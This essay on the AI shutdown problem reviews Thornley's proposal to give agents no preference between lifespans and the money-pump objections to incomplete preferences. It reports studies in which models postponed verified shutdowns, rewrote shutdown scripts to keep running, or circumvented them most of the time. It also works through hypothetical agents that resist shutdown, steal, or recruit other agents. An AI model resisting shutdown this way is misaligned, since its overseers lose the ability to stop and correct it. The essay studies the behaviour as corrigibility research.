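# Preferential gaps and shutdown: can agents with incomplete preferences be exploited step by step, and would training close the gaps?

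## The shutdown problem and the idea of having no preference about lifespan

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that does useful work and still lets people turn it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) set it out formally, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley later condensed it into three requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button. It must not try to prevent or cause the button being pressed. And it must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last requirement makes the others hard to meet. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and an agent with almost any other goal also gets further with it by staying on.

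To solve the shutdown problem, Thornley proposes an agent with no preference about how long it runs. It would choose at random between a longer life and a shorter one, however much it could get done in the longer one, so it would have no reason to spend effort on staying switched on. Decision theorists call such an agent's preferences incomplete. According to a well-known family of arguments, others can exploit any agent with incomplete preferences.

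### What current models do when told to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, measured how today's AI agents respond to an order to stop. They took recordings of agents working on programming and command-line tasks, cut each one at some point, inserted a shutdown request and let a model continue from there. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. Across seven models and 63,000 tests, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on a third, Terminal-Bench 2. The highest rate for any one model on any one set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

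Those rates are low partly because of doubt about the request, which 38.6% of the non-compliant replies on Terminal-Bench 2 called suspicious. The more telling cases are those in which a model confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine and still did not stop. Kimi K3, for instance, postponed a scheduled shutdown, citing a fix that was "complete and unsubmitted", which is a very small-scale version of Russell's coffee example.

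Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, reports a much higher figure. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to stay running in 40% of the relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12% with them. But Concordia AI also saw frequent signs that models recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test, so 40% is a poor guide to ordinary use.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that evidence of this kind supports much alarm. His main example is an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who told models partway through a list of maths problems that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only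 to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later removed the behaviour entirely in three leading models by telling them how to comply. Thorstad also points out that nothing important depended on the task. These points seem fair. The tests show that some models sometimes weigh an order to stop against finishing their work. They don't show whether a far more capable agent would do so routinely, and people have turned to theory to answer that question.

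### Lives, lotteries and plans

The theory divides time into discrete steps. At each timestep, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. A *trajectory* is one possible life of the agent, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. Its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. The agent rarely knows exactly which trajectory will follow from an action, so it chooses between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. A trajectory that is certain to follow also counts as a lottery, with probability 1 on that trajectory.

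A *decision tree* represents such a situation as branching paths, each ending in an outcome. The agent chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines it at others. A *plan* specifies what the agent will choose at each choice point it might reach, so every plan results in some trajectory or lottery. A plan is *dominated* if the agent prefers the result of another plan it could have followed. Someone who trades a good umbrella for a worse one and then pays to get the good one back has followed a dominated plan, because doing nothing would have left her with both the good umbrella and the money.

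"Preference" itself has a technical meaning here. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, defines it by behaviour:

- An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X in choices between the two.
- An agent lacks a preference between X and Y if and only if it would choose between them stochastically, taking sometimes one and sometimes the other.

Thornley uses "preference" as shorthand for what an agent does, since that is what matters to whoever builds a shutdownable agent. The definition is not meant as an account of what preferences really are. It does not require even odds, so an agent that takes X nine times in ten still lacks a preference between X and Y. Some other writers say an agent lacks a preference when it sticks with whichever option it already has, whereas an agent that lacks a preference in Thornley's sense would sometimes swap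 if offered a trade.

### Why neutrality is a knife edge

Soares and colleagues began with the standard agent of decision theory, which assigns a numerical utility to each outcome and maximises expected utility. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers then choose whether to press the button, and the agent acts again. The agent's utility comes from its ordinary goal if the button isn't pressed, and from a fixed reward for shutting down if it is. If this reward is too small, the agent will accept a loss on its ordinary goal to make a press less likely. If it is too large, the agent will accept such a loss to make a press more likely, and might even do deliberate harm to provoke one.

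Some made-up numbers show how little room lies in between. Let the agent expect 10 units of utility if it keeps running, and let the chance of a press be one half. For a cost of 1 unit, which it bears only if it keeps running, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Write *r* for the shutdown reward. Then:

- leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*r*, or 5 + 0.5*r*;
- working to prevent a press is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*r*, or 8.1 + 0.1*r*;
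- working to cause a press is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*r*, or 0.9 + 0.9*r*.

The agent tries to prevent a button press whenever *r* is below 7.75 and tries to cause one whenever *r* is above 10.25. If the penalty for interfering falls to 0.1, the safe band shrinks to roughly 9.78 to 10.03. As the penalty approaches zero, the band narrows to 10, the amount the agent could get by continuing to run. So an approximate balance may be enough if the penalty is large, as Soares and colleagues note, but a capable agent is likely to find ways to interfere that carry little penalty.

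Finding the right value once would not be enough either. If an agent starts out balanced between staying on and shutting down and then wins the lottery, it expects more from staying on and acquires a reason to avoid shutdown. Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the utility function, so that on shutdown the agent receives whatever it would have expected to achieve by continuing. This keeps the balance when the agent's prospects change, but it distorts the agent's other choices. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, it expects 10, because it evaluates every plan as if the button will stay unpressed, and with the arm in place an unpressed button means heads. The same agent will not accept even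 a tiny loss to ensure that the machines it builds obey shutdown commands.

Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) shows that the difficulty extends beyond this particular way of combining two utility functions. He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Under the six conditions of his First Theorem, an agent that prefers the lottery it expects with the button unpressed will reliably choose to prevent a press, and one that prefers the lottery it expects after a press will reliably choose to cause one. Most of these conditions are mild. For example, the agent has to think at least one timestep ahead and prefer better chances of things it prefers. Thornley also proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up early on to manipulate the button later.

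Thorstad accepts the First Theorem but questions how widely it applies. His dog would prefer to eat whatever it has picked up on a walk, yet drops it when told to. A shutdown request likewise changes the situation. It gives the agent evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and an agent that cares about what people want will not be indifferent between honouring the request and defying it. The second point challenges one of the theorem's six conditions, which says that the agent does not care about tampering with the button in itself. Thornley had anticipated this objection. He thinks nobody could currently be confident of having trained an aversion to tampering that is general and strong enough, because there are so many ways to tamper and it is so hard to predict what such systems will do. The theorem is harmless if training can reliably produce an agent like Thorstad's dog, and the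 proposal about lifespans is for the case in which training can't.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

By the First Theorem, then, an agent that leaves the button alone should have no preference between what happens after a press and what happens without one. Whether this can hold in more than a few isolated cases depends on the kind of lack of preference the agent has.

Most people have no preference between two envelopes that each contain three dollar bills, but adding a fourth bill to either envelope would make them prefer that one. *Indifference* is a lack of preference that any improvement or worsening of either option would end. These changes are usually called *sweetening* and *souring*. A+ is a slightly better version of A, and A− is a slightly worse one.

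In Thornley's example, a customer chooses between ice creams on three days. On Monday she picks at random between pistachio and mint. On Tuesday she picks at random between pistachio and mint choc chip. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and she reliably picks mint choc chip over plain mint. She prefers mint with the chips, but adding them did not make her prefer it to pistachio. Her lack of preference between pistachio and mint is a *preferential gap* because it persists when one option is improved, or "sweetened".

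No single utility function can describe this customer's preferences. A utility function would give a higher number to whatever she prefers, so pistachio and mint would need the same number, because she prefers neither to the other. Pistachio and mint choc chip would need the same number for the same reason. Mint and mint choc chip would then have equal numbers too, but on Wednesday she did have a preference between them. Nothing she does on any of the three days is odd, so it is more natural to conclude that a single scale is the wrong way to describe her preferences than that she is confused.

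An agent has *complete preferences* if it has no preferential gaps, so that every lack of preference is indifference. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* gives a short proof that a useful agent with complete preferences must have a preference between some lives of different lengths. Suppose that such an agent prefers one long life, *l*₂, to another of the same length, *l*₁. It could hardly be useful without some preferences of that kind. If it lacks a preference between *l*₁ and a short life, *s*, it must be indifferent between them, and because it prefers *l*₂ to *l*₁, it also prefers *l*₂ to *s*. If it instead lacks a preference between *s* and *l*₂, it must prefer *s* to *l*₁ for the same reason. It therefore cannot lack a preference in both cases.

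This problem gets worse as the agent distinguishes between more outcomes. In his 2024 paper, Thornley describes an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are the same length. The six short lives and six long lives can be paired in 36 ways. If the agent's preferences are complete (and also transitive and independent of what else is on offer), it can lack a preference between the short life and the long one in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more it prefers one life to the other, so by the First Theorem it will have a reason to interfere with the button whenever one of those pairs is at stake. The utility functions in *Corrigibility* have the same problem, because any agent that maximises expected utility has complete preferences.

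### Preferences only between lives of equal length

If completeness causes the shutdown problem, an obvious option is to train agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that satisfies POST has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths. This plan is called the POST-Agents Proposal, formerly the Incomplete Preferences Proposal.

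Under POST, the fact-discovering agent still prefers five facts to four within each length, so it still has something to work towards, but it now lacks a preference in all 36 mixed pairs. Each of these is a preferential gap, so adding or removing facts on one side does not create a preference.

The gaps are also far wider than any that people are likely to have. The ice cream customer's gap is local, because she might well start to prefer pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint. The POST-agent's gaps are global, so no improvement or worsening, however large, creates a preference between lives of different lengths. It would choose at random between a long life with a million discoveries and a short one with none, and also between a short life with a million discoveries and a long one with none. Thornley sees no reason why gaps, if they are possible at all, should have a maximum size,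 and as a point of logic that seems right. But gaps this wide do make the agent strange, and Thorstad objects that they also make it worse, since a longer life is often worth preferring for the good an agent can do with the extra time.

Thornley favours trying to train agents to do what people want, or at least never to resist shutdown, and offers POST as a third line of defence in case both attempts fail. He argues that both targets are complicated because human wishes are complicated. For example, an agent may persuade a user to keep it running by doing good work, but persuading the user by manipulation counts as resistance, and the agent would have to learn the difference. POST requires only that the agent choose randomly between lives of different lengths. It places almost no demands on the agent's preferences among lives of the same length, so it could apply even to an agent whose training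 had gone wrong and left it caring only about making paperclips. Whether, and by how much, simple conditions are easier to train is an empirical question.

POST by itself covers only choices where each option leads to a particular life for certain, but real choices involve lotteries. Thornley needs further conditions to get from POST to the behaviour he wants, which he calls Neutrality. A neutral agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability from one length of life to another.

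This approach requires the agent to have incomplete preferences, and the ice cream example suggests why that may be a problem. If the customer has a mint choc chip, and we offer to swap it for pistachio and later to swap the pistachio for plain mint, she might accept both offers, since neither would give her something she likes less than what she has. But she would end up with an ice cream she likes less than the one she started with. Could someone similarly lead an agent that has no preference between its possible lifespans through a series of acceptable choices to a result it disprefers? If so, would the agent or its training close the preferential gaps that were supposed to keep it from resisting shutdown?

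## How gaps between lifespans are meant to stop an agent resisting shutdown

POST applies only when the agent is certain which life each option leads to, so Thornley needs several short proofs to get from POST to an agent that does not interfere with its shutdown button. In these proofs he adds conditions that he expects competent agents to meet anyway. Exploitation arguments threaten only the steps that rely on preferential gaps.

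### From lives to lotteries

Two lotteries are *same-length* if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory-lengths, in whatever proportions. A lottery split 60/40 between lives of one and two timesteps is same-length with one split 90/10 between them. Other pairs of lotteries have only some lengths in common, or none. Thornley wants the agent to have preferences only between same-length lotteries, a condition he calls POSL. Developers could train for it directly, he thinks, but it also follows from POST plus three further conditions:

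- *Negative Dominance*: an agent that prefers lottery X to lottery Y must prefer some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y.
- *Acyclicity*: the agent's preferences never run in a circle.
- *Non-Arbitrariness*: if the agent has any preference between lotteries that share only some of their lengths, it also has one in the clearest cases, where one option very probably gives a better life and never gives a worse one.

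When two lotteries have no lengths in common, POST implies that the agent has no preference between any outcome of one and any outcome of the other. By Negative Dominance, it then has no preference between the lotteries.

Options are harder to compare when their possible lifespans only partly overlap. Suppose an agent wants to add money to its user's bank account. Option A is certain to add $3 in a life of one timestep. Option B has a two-thirds chance of adding $2 in a life of one timestep, and otherwise adds $5 in a life of two. A looks like the better choice, because it will probably add more money in a life of the same length, and otherwise the agent has no preference between A's $3 in the short life and B's $5 in the long one. But Thornley constructs a table in which this reasoning leads to cyclic preferences. The three states of the world are equally likely, and each cell gives the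 money added and the number of timesteps.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, one | $3, one | $3, one |
| B | $2, one | $2, one | $5, two |
| C | $1, one | $4, two | $4, two |
| D | $3, two | $3, two | $3, two |
| E | $5, one | $2, two | $2, two |
| F | $4, one | $4, one | $1, two |

Each option gives a better life than the one below it in two of the three states. In the remaining state the two lives differ in length, so the agent has no preference between them. F compares to A in the same way. An agent that preferred A to B for this reason would also have to prefer B to C, and so on down to F and back to A, which would violate Acyclicity. It therefore cannot have preferences in the clearest cases, and by Non-Arbitrariness it has none in the less clear ones. Adding more states and options produces the same cycle, however strictly one reads "very probably".

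Non-Arbitrariness seems the least secure of the three conditions. A trained network might have a few isolated preferences between partly overlapping lotteries without having the more systematic ones, and it would not obviously be less competent as a result. But the later shutdown proof needs only the result for lotteries with no lengths in common, which does not depend on Non-Arbitrariness.

### Why the agent would not resist half the time

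POST-agents choose at random between lives of different lengths. If resisting shutdown meant a long life and allowing it meant a short one, they would sometimes resist, which is not good enough.

Thornley answers that a competent agent never sees the choice that way. Resisting might give it a 1% chance of shutdown at timestep 1 and a 99% chance at timestep 2, and allowing shutdown might reverse those odds. Both lotteries give each length some chance, so they are same-length lotteries, and POSL permits a preference between them.

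Thornley concludes that a competent agent always gives some probability to every possible length of its life, whichever action it takes. Suppose an agent gave some length zero probability if it took a certain action, and then took that action. If it updated its beliefs on evidence in the standard way, it could never raise that probability, however strong the evidence. It might also bet everything it had against that length in return for nothing.

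This fits an ideal reasoner better than a neural network, which might ignore very small chances. If a deployed agent treated an early shutdown as impossible once it had resisted, its two options would no longer be same-length lotteries. Under POSL, the agent would then choose between them at random.

### The wheel and the bribe

POSL permits a preference for allowing shutdown but does not supply one. To explain where that preference would come from, Thornley returns to the ice cream shop example. The shop gives a customer a free ice cream and spins a wheel to pick the flavour: vanilla, chocolate, strawberry, mint or pistachio. She has no preference between any of them. For a dollar, the seller offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of her choice, though he cannot reduce any flavour's chance to zero. She will surely refuse. She would also refuse if she had to give up the dollar only when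 one particular flavour came up, or if she had to accept a blander version of some flavour instead of paying. This holds whether she is indifferent between the flavours or has preferential gaps between them.

Thornley calls the general condition If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, or ILPACS. Let lottery X give X₁ with probability *p*₁, X₂ with probability *p*₂ and so on, and let Y give Y₁ with probability *q*₁, Y₂ with probability *q*₂ and so on, with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. The agent prefers X to Y if:

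- it has no preference between any two of X₁, X₂ and the rest;
- it prefers at least one of them to its counterpart in Y;
- it prefers each of the others to its counterpart, or is indifferent between the two.

The change from the *p*s to the *q*s is the shift in probability, and the worse outcomes in Y are its cost.

Thornley gives two further reasons to expect this of a competent agent. One is that violating ILPACS looks incoherent. Suppose the customer is willing to spin the wheel on Mondays, when she could pick a flavour instead, but offers a bribe on Tuesdays, when she has to spin. Her willingness to spin is odd if she likes some flavours more than others, and the bribe is odd if she doesn't.

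The other reason concerns training. A coffee-fetching agent that picks at random between two identical cups does no harm, so its developers have no reason to train it to stop. But if a barista is about to hand it one of the cups at random and the agent bribes him to favour the right-hand one, it wastes its user's money, so training will discourage the bribe. Thornley generalises that when a trained agent chooses at random, its user probably has no preference either, and would not want it to spend resources to change the odds.

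The generalisation is weaker for lifespans than for coffee. Under the POST-Agents Proposal, developers train the agent to choose at random between long and short lives, and a user may well care which it chooses. Ordinary training would then sometimes reward the agent for giving something up to stay on. The argument from coherence does not have this problem, and developers could also train the agent directly not to give things up to shift between lifespans, as Thornley suggested in his earlier account.

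### Neutrality and the paperclip case

Given POSL and ILPACS, the proof of Neutrality is short. Neutrality requires the agent always to choose lottery X over a same-length lottery Y if it prefers what X gives to what Y gives at one or more lengths and is indifferent between them at all the others.

We can prove this by dividing both lotteries by length. X₁ is what X gives if the life has the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it gives at the next length, and so on, and likewise for Y. The pieces of X all have different lengths, so by POSL the agent has no preference between any two of them. Each piece of X is at least as good as the matching piece of Y, and at least one is better. The lotteries contain the same lengths, and more than one of them (otherwise there is nothing to shift), so every piece has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. X and Y therefore meet all the conditions of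 ILPACS, and the agent prefers X.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It knows that people want to shut it down. It can let them, or it can give up one paperclip now to make an early shutdown much less likely.

| | Shutdown after one timestep | Shutdown after two timesteps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
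| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected number of paperclips will resist shutdown, because resisting gives it 1.8 on average and allowing gives it 1.2. A neutral agent instead compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 if it lives for one timestep, and 3 rather than 2 if it lives for two, so it allows shutdown. The only advantage of resisting is that it makes the longer life more likely, and the neutral agent will not give up even one paperclip for that.

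Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested language models on choices of this kind in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). They first trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose at random between long and short lives whose outcomes were certain. Then they gave the models 500 choices between lotteries. In one, a model drafting a mayor's speech can spend effort making a later shutdown more likely. This lowers the draft's score from 4 to 3 if shutdown comes early and from 9 to 8 if late, but raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5.

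Before the training, Qwen gave interfering an average probability of 0.62 and Llama gave it 0.42. Afterwards the averages were 0.30 and 0.23, and interfering was almost never either model's most likely answer. This is some evidence that models trained to choose randomly between lifespans also become reluctant to make sacrifices for longer ones, even without training on lotteries. But Neutrality requires a probability of zero, and both models were still well above that.

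### Whether the neutral agent reasons badly

The neutral agent's reasoning about paperclips resembles a well-known mistake. Thorstad compares it to a tax-dodger's argument. Either the authorities will jail him for not paying or they won't, and in both cases he would rather have kept his money, so he doesn't pay. He overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already discussed a similar case from the decision theorist James M. Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. The owner would rather not have paid, whether she comes back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, but she should pay because it makes a smashed windscreen much less likely.

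Thornley replies that the car owner's reasoning fails because she prefers paying $10 and having an intact windscreen to keeping the $10 and having a smashed one. The POST-agent does not prefer a two-timestep life with 2 paperclips to a one-timestep life with 1, so it has no reason to pay for a better chance of the longer life. This seems to answer the charge of bad reasoning, since the agent's choice is consistent with its preferences.

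Thorstad thinks giving an agent these preferences has a large downside, which he calls a "safety tax". He imagines an agent that collects coins over a life of two timesteps, which it can extend to five by pressing a button. A POST-agent presses the button only some of the time, however many coins the extra timesteps would bring.

A neutral agent can be reckless when the time of shutdown is uncertain. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly, with a 99% chance of staying on long enough to make another $100. Or it can steal $2, with a 99% chance that people shut it down before it makes anything more. Working earns the user about $100 in expectation, and stealing about $3. But the neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more than working whether its life is short or long.

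Thornley argues that no agent that reliably allows shutdown can avoid this. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but the $1 option is now to disable the shutdown button and the $2 option is to carry on working and accept a likely shutdown. People now want the agent to take the $2 option. If its preferences depend only on how much money it makes at each timestep, it will choose the same way in both cases, so an agent that refused to steal would also disable the button. Thornley proposes shutting the thief down and retraining it to disprefer stealing for every lifespan, which people can do because the agent lets them. This is a reasonable reply if the first theft is minor, but a poor one if the reckless act does irreversible damage.

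### When resisting costs nothing

So far the agent has had only two options. To cover choices among more than two, Thornley adds a condition called *Maximality*. Under this condition, the agent never chooses a lottery if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among all the remaining lotteries.

His last premise, Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC), is about the agent's situation. It holds when, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available way of allowing shutdown that is same-length with it, that the agent prefers at one or more lengths, and that is no worse at any other. Neutrality then makes the agent prefer some way of allowing shutdown to each way of resisting it, so by Maximality the agent never resists. If trying to cause a shutdown is costly in the same way, a parallel argument shows that the agent won't do that either.

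Thornley thinks ReSIC is true in almost all situations, because resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could usually have used directly to pursue whatever it values.

The simplest case is accidental resistance. A paperclip-making agent builds a factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. Blocking the button took no resources that the agent could have put to better use, so ReSIC is false. But the agent isn't trying to protect itself, and it would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else. Thornley's solution is to have several ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

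A more awkward exception arises when the agent would learn something about itself from surviving. In the paperclip case, the agent might take having resisted and survived as evidence that it is powerful. It would then expect to make 10 paperclips in a two-timestep life if it resists, against 3 if it allows shutdown. Allowing shutdown is still better if the life is short, but resisting is now better if the life is long, so Neutrality does not settle the choice. Thornley adds a stronger condition for such cases, Neutrality+, but it does not guarantee the safe choice either. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ adds up its utility at each length while ignoring how likely each length is. If paperclips count equally at both lengths, resisting scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4.

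Thornley replies that if the agent allows shutdown and survives anyway, that suggests people will let it continue its work. This is also good news, and he expects it usually to matter more, because the agent will probably know less about people's intentions than about its own power. He adds that both kinds of news matter less as the agent becomes more certain of the facts, while the drawbacks of resisting remain. People can add to those drawbacks, for instance by refusing to trade with agents that resist, or by training agents to have an aversion to resisting, which would help even if it were weak and patchy.

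Thornley's most interesting reply is that surviving after a feeble effort to resist would be even stronger evidence of the agent's power than surviving after a serious one. If it would lead the agent to expect 11 paperclips instead of 10, the neutral agent prefers the feeble effort. In Thornley's example, that effort raises its chance of surviving the first timestep only from 0.1 to 0.1001, so the agent may still resist, but to almost no effect. How widely the reply applies depends on whether a feeble effort is always available and always likely to fail. A very capable agent might be able to resist successfully with little effort.

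The third exception is that a neutral agent might create many other agents, simply because more agents can make more paperclips, and the new agents might resist shutdown. Thornley concedes that POST doesn't rule this out: if creating other agents looks good enough for every possible lifespan, a POST-agent will do it. He offers two reassurances. First, the easiest way for an artificial agent to get help is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. Making capable agents that are not neutral would probably require a training process, which would leave the first agent with an alignment problem of its own. Second, a neutral agent won't give up anything to hide its actions just to avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice. The first reassurance is less convincing if the agent can enlist another developer's model, which needs no new training and may never have been neutral.

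These exceptions weaken the result but don't overturn it. Thornley first claimed that the costliness premise holds in all cases, and now claims only that it holds in almost all. That seems about right for an agent that isn't powerful enough to resist shutdown easily.

### Where the proof needs the gaps

The proof of Neutrality relies on preferential gaps because ILPACS applies only if the agent has no preference between the pieces of the lottery it keeps, and those pieces differ in length. The gaps don't appear in Maximality or ReSIC. Once POSL has served its purpose, the agent also need never choose directly between a long life and a short one, since all its options in use are same-length lotteries.

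An agent that was exactly indifferent between 1 paperclip in a short life and 3 in a long one would also turn down Resist. But if the long life offered 4 paperclips, that agent would prefer it, and ILPACS would no longer apply. An agent with a preferential gap would still have no preference between the two lives, so the proof can cover every choice of this kind, not just the few where an agent would be exactly indifferent. Sami Petersen, who has worked with Thornley on the proposal, derives Neutrality differently. He sorts trajectories into classes with no gaps inside them and compares lotteries class by class, so his proof needs the gaps to keep lives of different lengths in separate classes.

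Suppose an agent closed some of its gaps to protect itself from exploitation, and came to prefer 2 paperclips in a long life to 1 in a short one. Like Joyce's car owner, it would then have a reason to give something up for better odds. Neutrality would no longer follow, and if the agent ranked all its possible lives by total paperclips, it would give up a paperclip to resist shutdown.

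## How acceptable steps can lead to a worse outcome

The customer who swapped mint choc chip for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, went through a small *money pump*: a series of choices in which an agent that follows its preferences ends up with a dominated result. The name comes from versions in which the agent loses cash to whoever makes the offers. For a POST-agent, the options are lives instead of flavours. Consider one that cares only about making paperclips, and four lives it could lead:

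| Life | Length | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | one timestep | 6 |
| A | one timestep | 5 |
| A− | one timestep | 4 |
| B | two timesteps | 7 |

The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−, and it has a preferential gap between B and each of the other three. For simplicity, suppose it chooses which life to lead before its first timestep, by accepting or refusing swaps. Suppose also that it knows in advance which swaps it will be offered. Otherwise, we could blame a bad result on its lack of information rather than on its preferences, as Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

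### Souring and sweetening

In the *single-souring money pump*, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, the agent starts with A and can keep it or swap it for B. If it takes B, it can keep B or swap it for A−. Neither swap goes against its preferences. But if it accepts both, it makes 4 paperclips in a life of one timestep, when it could have made 5 in the same time by keeping A.

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it lacks a preference. It then keeps A half the time, and ends up with B a quarter of the time and A− the remaining quarter.

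The *single-sweetening money pump* begins with the same offer, but the later offer is to swap B for A+. If the agent again decides by coin toss, it ends up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A+ a quarter of the time. This time A is the dominated result, because the agent could have had A+ by accepting both swaps. It therefore gets a dominated result half the time, twice as often as in the souring pump, even though it still has what it started with.

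Neither pump would work on an agent that was indifferent between A and B and looked ahead. Making either option better or worse ends indifference, so this agent would prefer B to A− and refuse A−. It would also prefer A+ to B, so it would take B in the sweetening pump to get to A+. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues more generally in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that an ordinary utility maximiser would be no easier to exploit if we merely relabelled all its indifference as preferential gaps. An agent becomes easier to exploit only if it still lacks a preference after one option is made somewhat worse.

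A POST-agent's lack of preference between two options persists however much worse one of them is made, so a single round of swaps can leave it much worse off. It could start with a million paperclips in a one-timestep life, swap that for B, and then swap B for a one-timestep life with a single paperclip. Each swap would be as acceptable to it as the ones in the table.

### Why the steps don't add up

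Each time the agent accepts a swap in the souring pump, it gets something no worse than what it had. The final result can still be worse than the starting point, because "no worse than" does not always carry over from one step to the next when preferences have gaps. For example, A− is no worse than B, and B is no worse than A, yet A− is worse than A.

To see what goes wrong, we can give each life two scores, one for paperclips made in a one-timestep life and one for those made in a two-timestep life. A is (5, 0), A− is (4, 0) and B is (0, 7). One option *Pareto-dominates* another if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. As long as every life contains some paperclips, the agent prefers one life to another exactly when the first Pareto-dominates the second.

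At the first offer, neither (5, 0) nor (0, 7) Pareto-dominates the other. At the second, neither (0, 7) nor (4, 0) does. The agent takes a Pareto-undominated action both times but ends up with (4, 0), which (5, 0) dominates. The comparison at the second offer leaves out (5, 0) because the agent can no longer get it. Choosing undominated actions one at a time therefore does not guarantee an undominated plan. An agent that gives each life a single score and can foresee its own later choices does not have this problem. It can work back from the last choice, always keeping the highest score still within reach, and will arrive at the highest score in the whole tree.

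### Sticking with what one has

An obvious safeguard is the *status-quo rule*, under which an agent keeps what it has unless someone offers it something it prefers. Some writers call this a veto rule, because a committee behaves this way if every member can block a trade. Here the committee could have one member who cares only about one-timestep lives and another who cares only about two-timestep lives. A swap from A to B would give the first member 5 fewer paperclips, so that member would veto it.

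The status-quo rule protects the agent from the souring pump, because the agent always keeps A and so is never offered A−. But it also always keeps A in the sweetening pump, so it never gets A+, whereas the coin-tosser keeps A only half the time. Foresight doesn't help. The agent knows that if it had B, it would refuse to swap it for A+, for the same reason that it now refuses to swap A for B. It therefore expects that accepting the first offer would only get it B.

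Thornley has a different objection to rules of this kind, which is that some sets of options have no obvious status quo. An agent that has just been switched on and could do its work in several ways does not already "have" any of the resulting outcomes, so it would need some other rule for choosing among them.

A coin-tosser could avoid both losses without closing any gaps by looking ahead. In the sweetening pump, taking B leads to either B or A+. Neither is worse than A, and one is better, so the agent should take B. In the souring pump, taking B leads to either B or A−. Neither is better than A, and one is worse, so the agent should keep A. Gustafsson defends this sort of caution, and then uses it to build a pump that the cautious agent cannot escape.

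### Losses that preferences compel and losses they permit

A money pump is *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. The standard example uses an agent with cyclic preferences. Suppose she prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and also prefers X−, a slightly worse version of X, to Y. She starts with X and knows she will get up to three offers, first X−, then Y, then Z. She can swap X for one of them, or refuse all three and keep X.

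She reasons backwards. If she reaches the last offer, she will take Z, because she prefers it to X. So at the offer before that, she will take Y, because she prefers it to Z. Her first choice is therefore between X− and Y, and she takes X−. She has given something up for nothing, and any other choice along the way would have gone against her preferences.

The souring pump, by contrast, is *non-forcing*, meaning that the agent's preferences permit the loss but do not compel it. The agent could refuse either swap without choosing anything it disprefers. Gustafsson himself thinks non-forcing pumps are implausible as exploitation schemes. If the agent decides each swap by tossing a coin, the exploiter gets what they want only a quarter of the time. Another quarter of the time, the exploiter gives up B and gets A, which may not be in their interest and gives the agent no reason to object.

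### How Gustafsson argues that permission is enough

Writers on AI safety have often treated the matter as settled, citing "coherence theorems" according to which any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated plans. Thornley examined the theorems they usually cite and found that none of them shows this. The best known, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. It does not concern dominated plans. Another, the Complete Class Theorem, does, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. So anyone who wants to show that gaps are a defect needs further premises, and Gustafsson sets his out carefully.

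He starts from the claim that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. Accepting both swaps in the souring pump is therefore an irrational sequence of choices. He then asks which of the two choices is at fault, and relies on three principles to find out:

- *Rational Decomposition*: if an agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, but it makes an irrational sequence of choices, then at least one of those choices is irrational.
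- *Decision-Tree Separability*: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about, and not on what it could have had earlier.
- *Future-Choice Independence*: whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

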